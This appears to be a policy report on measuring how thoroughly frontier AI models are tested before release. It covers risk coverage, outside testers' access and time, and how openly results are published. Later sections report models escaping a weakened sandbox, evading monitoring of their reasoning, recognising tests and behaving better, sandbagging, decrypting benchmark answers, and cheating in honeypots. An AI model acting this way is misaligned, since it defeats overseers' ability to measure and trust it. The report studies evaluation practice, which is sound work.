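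Suppose five developers have agreements with an institute and together release 20 models in a year. If nobody publishes which models the institute tested, the share it tested could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and knowing that the agreements exist doesn't narrow that range.

### Weighting models by use or capability

The simple share treats a model with a hundred million users and one with ten thousand as equals. Weighting fixes that:

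weighted coverage = total weight of tested models ÷ total weight of all models in the set

Suppose three models account for 70%, 20% and 10% of all use, and outsiders tested only the most popular one. Coverage is 33% unweighted and 70% weighted by use. Weighting by use suits harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, but it suits rare catastrophes much less well. A developer might restrict a model to a few vetted customers because it is so good at hacking, and that model would then get almost no weight. The weights are also hard to calculate because companies seldom release usage figures for each model, although Epoch AI publishes polling on how people use AI.

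Training compute is easier to find and could stand in for capability, but a few very large models would then dominate the result. Epoch gives numerical compute estimates for 25 of its 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Grok-3 accounts for about 37% of their combined compute. Counting Grok-3 as tested rather than untested before release would raise the weighted share by about 37 percentage points, compared with four points if every model counted equally. The compute estimate for a single model could also easily be wrong.

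Benchmark scores pose a different problem because the zero point on most scales is arbitrary. If a tested model scores 150 and an untested one scores 130, weighted coverage is 150 ÷ 280, or 54%. Subtracting 100 from both scores leaves the gap between the models unchanged but raises coverage to 50 ÷ 80, or 63%. Leaving the models unweighted and reporting the most capable ones separately is safer, but with only nine flagships, each group would be so small that one company's failure to disclose its testing could change the result substantially.

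## Which risks do the tests cover, and which do they leave out?

Developers of frontier models usually test whether their models can help with hacking or biological weapons, but they report much less about privacy, environmental impact and the people who label their data. The size of this gap depends on the list of risks used, since the same tests can cover every risk on one list and about half of those on another.

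### Building a grid of models and risks

To measure breadth, a counter lists the risks, makes a grid with a row for each risk and a column for each model, and scores each cell for depth. Breadth is then a simple share:

breadth = risks tested ÷ risks on the list

Suppose the list has six risks and the depth scale runs from 0 (no test) to 3 (very thorough). Testers give the first model one short question set on each risk, so it gets six scores of 1. They spend weeks on the second model but examine only two risks, so it gets two scores of 3 and four zeros. Breadth is 100% for the first model and 33% for the second, yet both have an average depth of 1. Publishing each model's score on every risk shows this difference.

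A grid that shows only whether each risk was tested can also mislead, because it leaves out how thorough the tests were. The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Meta tested whether Llama 4 could help with cyber attacks, but gave minimal details and no numbers. Another "yes" for cyber in the same grid is based on 100 hacking challenges at three levels of difficulty and two simulated attacks on a whole network.

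### Lists of catastrophes and lists of social harms

Developers' own lists of risks mostly concern catastrophes. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has two main categories, malicious use and loss of control (an AI system acting in ways people can't correct or stop). xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) keeps both and adds assessments of hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* covers similar risks, plus models' ability to do machine-learning research and an exploratory look at misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend). The three "tracked categories" in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) are biology and chemistry, cyber, and AI self-improvement.

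Researchers use very different lists of social harms. One common list has seven categories: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows how much the choice of list matters. Anthropic tested the model in all three of OpenAI's tracked categories, so its breadth on that list is 100%. On the social list, the card has sections on bias, harmful content and performance in different languages, and a short passage on the treatment of crowd workers. It has no heading for environmental costs, privacy or financial costs. A generous count gives it four out of seven, or 57%.

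Some tests fit neither list. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on health, hallucinations and users under 18, and Anthropic's card has sections on child safety and eating disorders. A developer scored against either list would get no credit for this work, even if all of it were excellent.

### What developers report about social harms

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) measured how much detail developers and outsiders publish about the seven social dimensions. The study appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Between July and October 2025, the researchers collected 186 release reports, each combining what a developer published when it launched a model, and 248 later sources. Outsiders produced 211 of the later sources and developers produced 17. In the remaining 20, developers gave results for both their own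 and other companies' models.

Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored the reports on each dimension:

- 0 means that the report described no evaluation.
- 1 means a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias.
- 2 means concrete information, such as a benchmark score, with little about the method.
- 3 means enough detail for a reader to understand the test properly or repeat it.

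Developers could also earn a 1 for environmental and financial costs by giving technical details, such as the type of chip used, that would let someone estimate those costs.

The scores are fairly reliable. Two people independently scored 390 items, agreeing exactly on 333 (85%) and to within one point on 375 (96%). Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.75 for the release reports and 0.83 for the later sources.

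First-party reports, meaning those by a model's own developer, averaged 0.77. Third-party reports averaged 2.64. The dimensions differed widely:

| Dimension | Release reports with no evaluation | Third-party scores in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
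| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

Google's release reports had the highest average score of any developer's, at 1.30. xAI scored 0.0 on every dimension across three models, which may not include Grok 4. A company that tested extensively, but only for malicious use and loss of control, could still score zero on this measure.

Reuel and colleagues also found that developers were reporting less about environmental costs and bias than they used to. Meta described its bias tests in detail for OPT and the first two Llama generations, but only vaguely for its latest release in the study. Across all developers, the average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.50 a year later, rose to 0.79 in late 2024, and was down to 0.18 by the third quarter of 2025. The 2022 figure comes from only four models.

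The evidence of a decline is weaker for bias. The average fell from 1.0 in the third quarter of 2023 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, but it jumped to 1.09 in the next quarter, the last in the study. That quarter included only 11 models, so a few detailed reports could account for the jump.

The researchers interviewed ten people to find out why developers report so little. Five worked at companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. A company employee said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that the company downplayed it because of the political climate. The same employee said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Another said that companies report nothing about the environment because they don't want to look bad.

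Other interviewees cited practical obstacles, including too few staff and a lack of good methods for most of the dimensions. Sensitive content gets more attention partly because it is easier to measure and partly because companies fear being embarrassed by a model that produces hate speech. The researchers found their interviewees through professional contacts, so the interviews can suggest motives but not show how common they are.

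### Do 0.77 and 2.64 compare like with like?

Missing evaluations count against developers but not against outsiders. A developer that releases a model and publishes nothing about privacy gets a zero, but if no outsider studies that model's privacy, no outside score enters the data. Outsiders' papers were also included only if they had passed peer review, which favours studies with well-described methods.

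Of the 1,302 scores for release reports, 873 (67%) are zero. The average score at release, calculated from the study's quarterly figures, is about 0.56, so the 429 scores above zero average about 1.7.

The published first-party average of 0.77 is higher than 0.56 because it also includes reports that developers issued after release. Like outsiders' studies, these reports enter the data only if they exist. They average about 2, judging by the published figures. Most of the gap between 0.77 and 2.64 therefore comes from developers publishing nothing, though outsiders still seem to describe their tests in more detail.

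When Reuel and colleagues calculate third-party averages for each developer's models, they enter a zero for any dimension that no outsider studied. Google's models average 2.11 from outsiders, against 1.30 in Google's own release reports, and Anthropic's average 1.66 against 0.51. The order reverses for EuroLLM, a European academic project, which averages 0.29 from outsiders and 0.71 from its developer. Even with the zeros, this method favors outsiders, because a study of one Google model is enough to give the whole company a score on that dimension.

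The mix of subjects matters too, because about half of the third-party scores concern sensitive content, which outsiders tend to describe well. Reuel and colleagues therefore fitted a separate statistical model to each dimension, allowing for the developer, its country, the year and other factors, though this can't make up for studies that outsiders never did. On six dimensions, developers' odds of reaching a higher score were between about nine and 100 times lower than outsiders'. They write that the gap holds on all seven, but the data contain no third-party scores for labour.

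All of these scores measure reporting, and are little evidence of how good the tests are. A developer that ran an excellent privacy test but kept it secret would get a 0, while one that fully described a useless test could get a 3. The researchers also left out reports that developers produced jointly with testers such as the British institute, METR and Apollo Research, because these cover subjects like biosecurity that aren't on the social list. The average of 0.77 therefore doesn't show how well developers test for catastrophic risks.

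### A grid for two models of late 2026

The grid below covers six risks drawn from both kinds of list. A score of 1 means one test, 2 means several tests by the developer, and 3 means several tests plus work by an outside tester on the same risk. The loss of control category includes tests of whether a model can do AI research by itself. The scores are minimums, because outsiders may have done undisclosed work.

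| Risk | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 3: Anthropic, outside testers | 2: OpenAI |
| Biology and chemistry | 2: Anthropic | 3: OpenAI, SecureBio |
| Loss of control | 3: Anthropic, METR | 2: OpenAI |
| Persuasion | 1: Anthropic | Unknown |
| Bias | 2: Anthropic | Unknown |
| Privacy | Unknown | Unknown |

Breadth is between 83% (5 of 6 risks) and 100% for the Anthropic model, and between 50% (3 of 6) and 100% for OpenAI's. Both could be 100% because some tests may not be visible in the reports. Someone may have tested GPT-6.2 Astra for persuasion, bias and privacy, even though these fall outside OpenAI's tracked categories. Anthropic may have included privacy tests among its tests of harmful requests without giving them a heading.

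Of the risks that Anthropic clearly tested, persuasion has the weakest evidence. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards ran influence campaigns against simulated people, and its score fell in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy to show differences between strong models and because simulated people may not react like real ones. For bias, Anthropic used a standard question-answering benchmark and a separate test of political even-handedness.

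OpenAI's score of 2 for loss of control may reflect a difference in what it disclosed. Its card for GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier, names the British institute and Apollo Research as outside testers of alignment, which would earn a 3. OpenAI also ran many tests of its own on the newer model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitoring of its written reasoning better than its predecessor in some tests.

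Testers may learn less than even a 3 suggests. In November 2026, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2 also voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

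Trials with people can provide evidence that automated tests can't, but they are hard to interpret. In one scenario of Anthropic's biology trial for Mythos 5.2, involving viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet graders have never rated any team's report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of the company's next biology threshold, but complains that nobody knows what result would have crossed it. Unless developers set a cutoff in advance, a deeper test may produce more data without making the decision clearer.

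### Should testers concentrate on the gravest risks?

Outside testers often have only days or weeks with a model, so testing for bias leaves less time for other tests. Google DeepMind (2025) says its safety framework addresses risks "in proportion to their severity". According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework 3.1*, the company's other safety practices deal with risks outside the framework.

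A simple calculation shows the appeal of this approach. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping someone kill a million people, which amounts to 100 expected deaths. Suppose also that a week of biology testing would halve that chance, preventing 50 expected deaths, while a week of testing medical advice would prevent 20. Biology testing is then the better choice, even though the catastrophe will almost certainly never happen.

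Timing strengthens the case, because anyone with access to a released model can measure its bias and the developer can then try to correct it, but nobody can take back instructions for a biological weapon. Outsiders already do a lot of work on some social harms, as the 1,388 third-party scores for sensitive content suggest, but few of them could test for biological weapons risks as well as a specialist.

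One such specialist is the biosecurity group SecureBio. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model, tested without its separate filters, that rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with all their safeguards on had refused throughout, so the public may never have been exposed to the weakness. Still, a general tester with one day for each of six risks could easily have missed it.

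People who want broader testing can reply that the calculation depends on a probability nobody knows. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, the week of biology testing prevents only five expected deaths, and testing the medical advice is four times as valuable. A developer that tests only for risks already on its list will also learn little about whether the list is right.

A shortage of testing time also can't explain some of the largest gaps, because a developer can report a model's electricity use and data workers' pay without running the model. Outsiders can't easily fill these gaps because they depend on the developer for the figures. The interviews suggest that developers leave them out partly because they are embarrassed and see no commercial benefit in reporting them.

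Testing for social harms only after release has drawbacks. Reuel and colleagues found that OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5 became available a year and a half after the model did, when many people had already chosen to use it. Outsiders also concentrate on popular American and Chinese models, so a less popular model may never get the later scrutiny that the argument for testing other risks first depends on. And performance on everyday harms can get worse between versions, which nobody would know without tests. thezvi noticed some slippage in Anthropic's results for Fable 5.2 but wasn't worried, since most of the scores were still very high.

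Because outside experts are scarce, there is a strong case for having them put the gravest risks first. That is a weak excuse for developers to skip easy tests or withhold figures they already have. An extra day of testing is best spent where it would reveal the most, and the twentieth day of hacking tests may well reveal less than the first day of privacy tests. A sensible compromise is for developers to run a quick automated check on every risk and for outside experts to spend most of their time on the gravest ones. A government programme could then reasonably focus on cyber risks, as the 2026 US order does, provided that somebody else covers the other risks in the grid and publishes enough for people to check.

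## How much access and time do outside testers get?

Most outside testers get between three days and three weeks to send prompts to an unreleased model and read its answers. They rarely see how the model works inside. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a developer can grant or withhold: access to the model, information about it, and time to test it.

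### What testers can do with the model

With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the replies, much as a customer does. The developer may add extras, such as earlier checkpoints, a helpful-only version, a way to turn off the filters, or the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers). The chain of thought helps a tester tell whether a model is unable to answer or is refusing to. Black-box testers find jailbreaks and dangerous abilities, but not reliably, because they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. The results therefore depend heavily on the tester's skill at prompting.

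Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability and then picking one. Grey-box testers can read those probabilities, change how the model picks, and see how the filters respond to each prompt. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden, so it gives a better idea of the most the model can do.

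White-box access gives testers full access to a model, including its activations (the numbers it computes as it works) and its gradients, which show how a small change to the model or its input would change the output. Testers can then alter the activations directly, search for attacks more efficiently, or look for internal signs that the model is lying. On open models, these methods have exposed harmful behaviour that prompting missed. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside tester who had tried them on a closed model.

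In their answers to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, companies described only black-box access. OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai gave at least one tester a version without safety training, and Google DeepMind turned off the filters. Google DeepMind and xAI capped the number of prompts testers could send, which limits how often testers can repeat a test.

### What developers tell testers

Charnock and colleagues grade disclosure as minimal, substantial or comprehensive for each of four kinds of useful information: the training data, the settings of the released product, the developer's own tests, and the safeguards. For the developer's own tests, a minimal disclosure might be a yes-or-no assurance that they found nothing alarming. A substantial one describes the methods, sample sizes and margins of error, and a comprehensive one includes the full reports and transcripts.

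Information can matter more to an outside assessment than testing does. For METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a member of staff. METR relied mainly on this information and on what it knew of earlier models, and supplemented it with its own tests on just three tasks. It concluded that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. The three tasks alone would have been weak evidence for that conclusion, but much of the evidence METR relied on came from the company whose model it was assessing.

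For Opus 5.5, three weeks later, METR (2026) used five tasks. It called both assessments preliminary.

### Three levels of access

Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a 2025 document meant to help them comply with the AI Act, undertake to give outside testers "appropriate" access. The Code leaves open what this means in practice. It allows for "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, and Charnock and colleagues match an access level (AL) to each:

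| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with a helpful-only version and the chain of thought | Mostly minimal, with more on safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Adds product settings and details of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

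They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models much more capable than their predecessors, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the results. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks, and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with any that remain. Developers have already granted some of this access. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have shown the British and American institutes how their filters are built and how those filters score particular prompts.

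The researchers acknowledge that matching the levels to the Code requires interpretation. The time column is the hardest to accept, because the Code's "best practice" means methods that developers generally accept, and none of the documented testing periods below reaches 20 business days. On testing time, AL1 describes signatories' commitments more accurately than developers' normal practice.

A single label can also hide a mixture, since a developer may combine black-box access with very full information.

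### How limited access hides dangerous abilities

A false negative is a test that misses a dangerous ability the model really has. Suppose a model gives a working answer to a dangerous question once in every 1,000 attempts. The chance that a black-box tester never sees that answer in *n* attempts is:

chance of missing it = 0.999^n

If a model gives a working answer to a request in one of every 1,000 attempts on average, a tester has a 90% chance of seeing none after 100 attempts and a 37% chance after 1,000. The tester needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. After release, a million such requests would produce about 1,000 working answers.

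A grey-box tester who already knows a dangerous answer can calculate the chance of the model writing it without making thousands of attempts. The tester multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to each token in that answer. This method works for one wording at a time, so it would still miss an answer that nobody had thought of.

Short tests cause false negatives in a different way, by leaving testers too little time to improve their tools. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can complete half of a set of hacking tasks. In three days, testers using their existing software get the model to complete 40%. With four weeks, they would have built better tools for it and reached 60%. The three-day result is accurate for the software they used, but the developer would wrongly conclude from it that the model was below the threshold.

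Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones or re-run tests that failed. With more time, testers can also repeat a surprising result, and may find that it was a fluke.

One kind of access can only partly make up for another. Seeing a model's output probabilities reduces the number of attempts a tester needs, which helps when time is short. But documentation won't reveal a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves) that the developer doesn't know about, and a tester with three days can't read hundreds of pages of internal results.

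Even a developer with full access can fail to draw out enough of a model's ability. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, this happened in one of Anthropic's tests of whether that model could time harmful actions strategically, and it made the company less confident in the result.

### What wider access costs

Testers with deeper access could leak or misuse more. An outsider can work out parts of a model's design from the probabilities it returns. A list of tricks that get past its filters would be valuable to criminals, and a dishonest tester could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. Testers who work for several developers may also accidentally pass trade secrets between them.

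Charnock and colleagues propose remedies that other industries use. The developer can keep the model on its own servers and let testers run grey-box and some white-box tests remotely. Testers' accounts can expire automatically and give access only to the files they need, while a log records what they do. Testers can read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room at the developer's offices, and non-disclosure agreements can restrict what they disclose.

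Someone at the developer has to set all this up and supervise it. Appointing one person to deal with the testers would help, as would following a common standard such as AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations and would leave the two sides less to negotiate.

The researchers think these measures would probably be enough. They argue mostly by analogy with other industries, and their argument is more convincing for grey-box access, which some developers have tried, than for white-box access. Secure enclaves, sealed computing environments that could let testers study a model without being able to copy it, are still inefficient for very large computations.

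Testing can also delay a release, even when security is better. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks later. A test of 20 business days takes four weeks, about two-fifths of that interval. The developer can save time by letting testers start before training ends, but the testers will then be working on a model that is still changing.

### How long testers had

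miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected quotations about testing periods from system cards and testers' reports. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research, and the author spot-checked and corrected it, advising anyone who needs verified figures to consult the originals. The table relies on that compilation for the models up to GPT-5.5. The figures for the last three models come from Anthropic's system card and METR's own reports. A week counts as five business days, and a range means that "days" could be calendar days or working days.

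| Model | Outside tester | Stated period | Business days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | METR | 7 days | 5–7 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2025) | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | British institute | 8 days | 6–8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | American institute | One week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | British institute | 3 working days | 3 |
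| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | American institute | One week | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | METR | Not stated | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | METR | 10 business days | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | METR | 10 business days | 10 |

The EU Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for "most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". The periods in the table range from 15% to 75% of that, and METR's two most recent are exactly half. GPT-4.5 came out before the Code existed, so its short test is not evidence that anyone broke a promise.

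AEF-1 has the same number but a narrower scope. As miclchen quotes it, at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems". Ten days of testing on a modest update could be consistent with AEF-1 but fall short of the Code's figure.

Some of the uncertainty about testing time arises because "days" can mean calendar days or working days. OpenAI wrote that METR's work on its o3 and o4-mini models spanned 15 days, whereas METR wrote that it took three weeks. If OpenAI counted working days, the two figures agree, and the 7 days for GPT-4.5 may also have been working days.

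The period of access, the period of testing and the time left before launch can also differ. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release on 7 August. It tested for three of those weeks and shared preliminary results on 1 August, which left OpenAI six days to act on them. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that its longest continuous access for an outside tester was between two and three weeks, which fits METR's account of the testing.

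Some developers may have given testers more time than the table suggests. Working from public information, Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given more than 20 business days. But Google DeepMind told the Institute that one tester had Gemini 2.5 Pro for between three and five weeks, and xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok-4, which would exceed 20 business days. Neither company named the testers, so outsiders can't ask them to confirm this.

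The number of testers matters too, since three people working for 20 days do less total work (60 person-days) than 70 people working for one day. Microsoft had more than 70 experts test GPT-5, although as a major investor in OpenAI it was hardly an independent tester. Few of the other statements about testing time include the number of staff.

Testers also need time between models to develop longer tasks. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview during a limited window in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a skilled person 16 hours or more. The model did so well that METR could say little more than that it had a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour task. An extra week with the model would have made little difference without longer tasks, which METR was still developing.

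Anthropic describes METR's work on Mythos 5.1 as pre-deployment testing, which moves the model from "probably" to "yes" under the counting rules used earlier. At least four of the seven Anthropic and OpenAI launches in that count (57%) therefore had outside testing before release, up from three.

### Why Apollo Research gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research, which looks for scheming in AI models, received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo therefore had at most eight business days before launch day, and it has indicated that it had less time than the dates suggest.

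Apollo decided not to provide a formal assessment. According to Anthropic's system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo would have needed new experiments that would have taken "a significant amount of time" to develop.

Apollo helped readers more by declining than it would have by running a few standard tests and reporting no scheming. Many people would have taken that result as evidence that the model was safe.

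### When the tested version isn't the released one

METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. For Mythos 5.2, METR had an early version that was better at AI research than the model Anthropic released, according to thezvi. METR's results therefore probably overstate the released model's ability in that area. Overstating ability is a fairly safe error, but testing a checkpoint weaker than the final model would falsely reassure people.

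More testing time can make this problem worse. To give testers 20 business days without delaying the release, a developer has to hand over a checkpoint at least four weeks early, and Charnock and colleagues warn that the model may change substantially before release.

It makes sense for outside testers to spend most of their time on an early checkpoint and then repeat the most important tests on the final version. Some developers have done something close to this. OpenAI gave outside testers both early checkpoints and final candidates of GPT-5. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tried to reproduce the outside testers' initial findings and compared the early snapshots with the final version, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic's approach requires no extra time from outside testers, but the public has to trust the developer's comparison.

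### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or it may hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its models had recognised tests in some scenarios and changed their behaviour, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company added that models may be doing this more consistently than researchers believe.

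Extra days don't solve the problem. Suppose a model recognises 40% of tests and always behaves well in those. In the other 60%, it misbehaves 5% of the time. Testers will see misbehaviour in 0.6 × 5% = 3% of all runs. Going from 100 runs to 10,000 will give them a more precise estimate of that 3%, but real users will see misbehaviour 5% of the time if the model never mistakes them for testers.

Tests of ability can also become unreliable when a model recognizes them. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out that it was taking this test and decrypted the answers. A high score obtained that way is weak evidence of how well the model can search.

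The newest models appear to recognise tests more often. In an audit Anthropic reported in November 2026, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal state reviewed each transcript. A second model then scored how far the model under test had treated the situation as a test and let that affect its behaviour. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the other results for the effect.

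*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on whether telling models they are being tested changes how often they cheat. It used a honeypot, an environment that tempts a model to cheat, and added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

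The author did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. It covers a single honeypot, and real testers seldom announce themselves so plainly. But the line announcing the test was the only thing that changed, so the drop is hard to explain unless Fable 5.2 responded to it. On a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5, though this may be partly because it recognised the honeypots.

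METR (2026) had generous black-box access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: the final checkpoint, the raw chain of thought and a version without guardrails. METR saw the model reasoning about the test environment and caught it cheating more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR also estimated the length of task, in human working hours, that the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust.

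METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. A future model that misbehaved much less might worry METR more, because it could have learned to avoid detection. Distinguishing a model that behaves well from one that hides its misbehaviour requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which METR says an ordinary pre-deployment evaluation doesn't provide. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

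## How much do developers and outside testers publish?

Public reports on AI tests rarely contain enough detail for others to repeat them, and developers can usually remove confidential details from an outside tester's report before publication. How much the public learns still varies widely between tests, even those run by the same organisation.

### A scale of openness

The scale below applies to each test separately, because a developer may publish a full account of one test and nothing about another.

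| Level | What the public can find out |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, not even that the test took place |
| 1 | That a test took place |
| 2 | Who did the test |
| 3 | The developer's summary of the results |
| 4 | The tester's own report |
| 5 | A report with enough method and data to repeat the test |

In late 2025, xAI said that outsiders had tested Grok-4 but didn't name them, which scores a 1. A developer that summarises the results without naming the tester gets a 3, with a note that the name is missing. Tests by a developer's own staff can score 3 or 5 but not 4, because the developer is also the tester.

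Outsiders can't count the tests at level 0, and testers may have agreed to keep them at that level. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer METR is working with and when the evaluation is due, and they refer to the model by a codename.

Three other questions need their own answers:

- How long before or after the release did the information appear?
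- Who could edit or block it?
- Can some researchers see evidence that the public can't?

A detailed report published six months after a model's release can't help a hospital decide whether to use the model in its first week, but it may still be very useful to a researcher studying how models change.

### Three METR tests on the scale

METR tested all three of these 2026 models, but the public learned about the tests in different ways.

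| Model | Level | Where and when METR's findings appeared | Who could edit or block them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | METR's report, 26 June | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| Mythos 5.1 | 3 | Anthropic's system card | Anthropic controls the card |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | METR's report, 22 September | Unclear |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) is also dated 26 June, the day a small group of trusted partners got the first access to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR published its report the same day, so it must have had the model earlier. This resolves one of the doubtful cases among the seven Anthropic and OpenAI launches, raising the number known to have had outside testing before release from at least four to at least five (71%).

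The GPT-5.6 Sol report falls short of a 5 because other researchers can't get everything METR had, such as the version without guardrails. METR also used benchmark scores from OpenAI in judging that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, and it drew on OpenAI's accounts of incidents inside the company.

Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page summarizes a separate test of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, scheming and sabotage. The summary is dated 9 July, 13 days after the first partners got the model.

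Mythos 5.1 scores lower because METR's findings seem to have appeared only in Anthropic's system card. METR's list of evaluation reports has no entry for the model. The Opus 5.5 report came out three weeks before Anthropic announced new publication terms for METR, so those terms may not have applied to it.

METR published its findings on launch day for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5, as it had for GPT-5 in August 2025. Testers can therefore publish promptly when they get early access and the developer cooperates. The American and British institutes took four weeks to publish their findings on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

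### Late and missing system cards

Google and OpenAI promised the Biden White House that they would publish reports for all significant new public models. But Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 weeks before it published safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. Until Google published its results, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had done any safety testing. In May 2025, xAI missed its own deadline for a safety report, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*.

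Some people argued that Google had kept its promise, because the White House commitments set no deadline. A measure of lateness therefore needs its own. The simplest is the date the first outside customers get the model, which the earlier counts also use as the release date. By that rule, OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card on time. The rule includes early previews because the people using them face whatever risks the model has, though developers may object that a preview isn't a full release.

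In May 2025, OpenAI responded to criticism by launching a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page it promised to update periodically. The hub covered harmful content, jailbreaks, hallucinations and how models rank conflicting instructions. None of these evaluations tested whether a model can help with hacking or biological weapons, so the hub couldn't replace a missing card.

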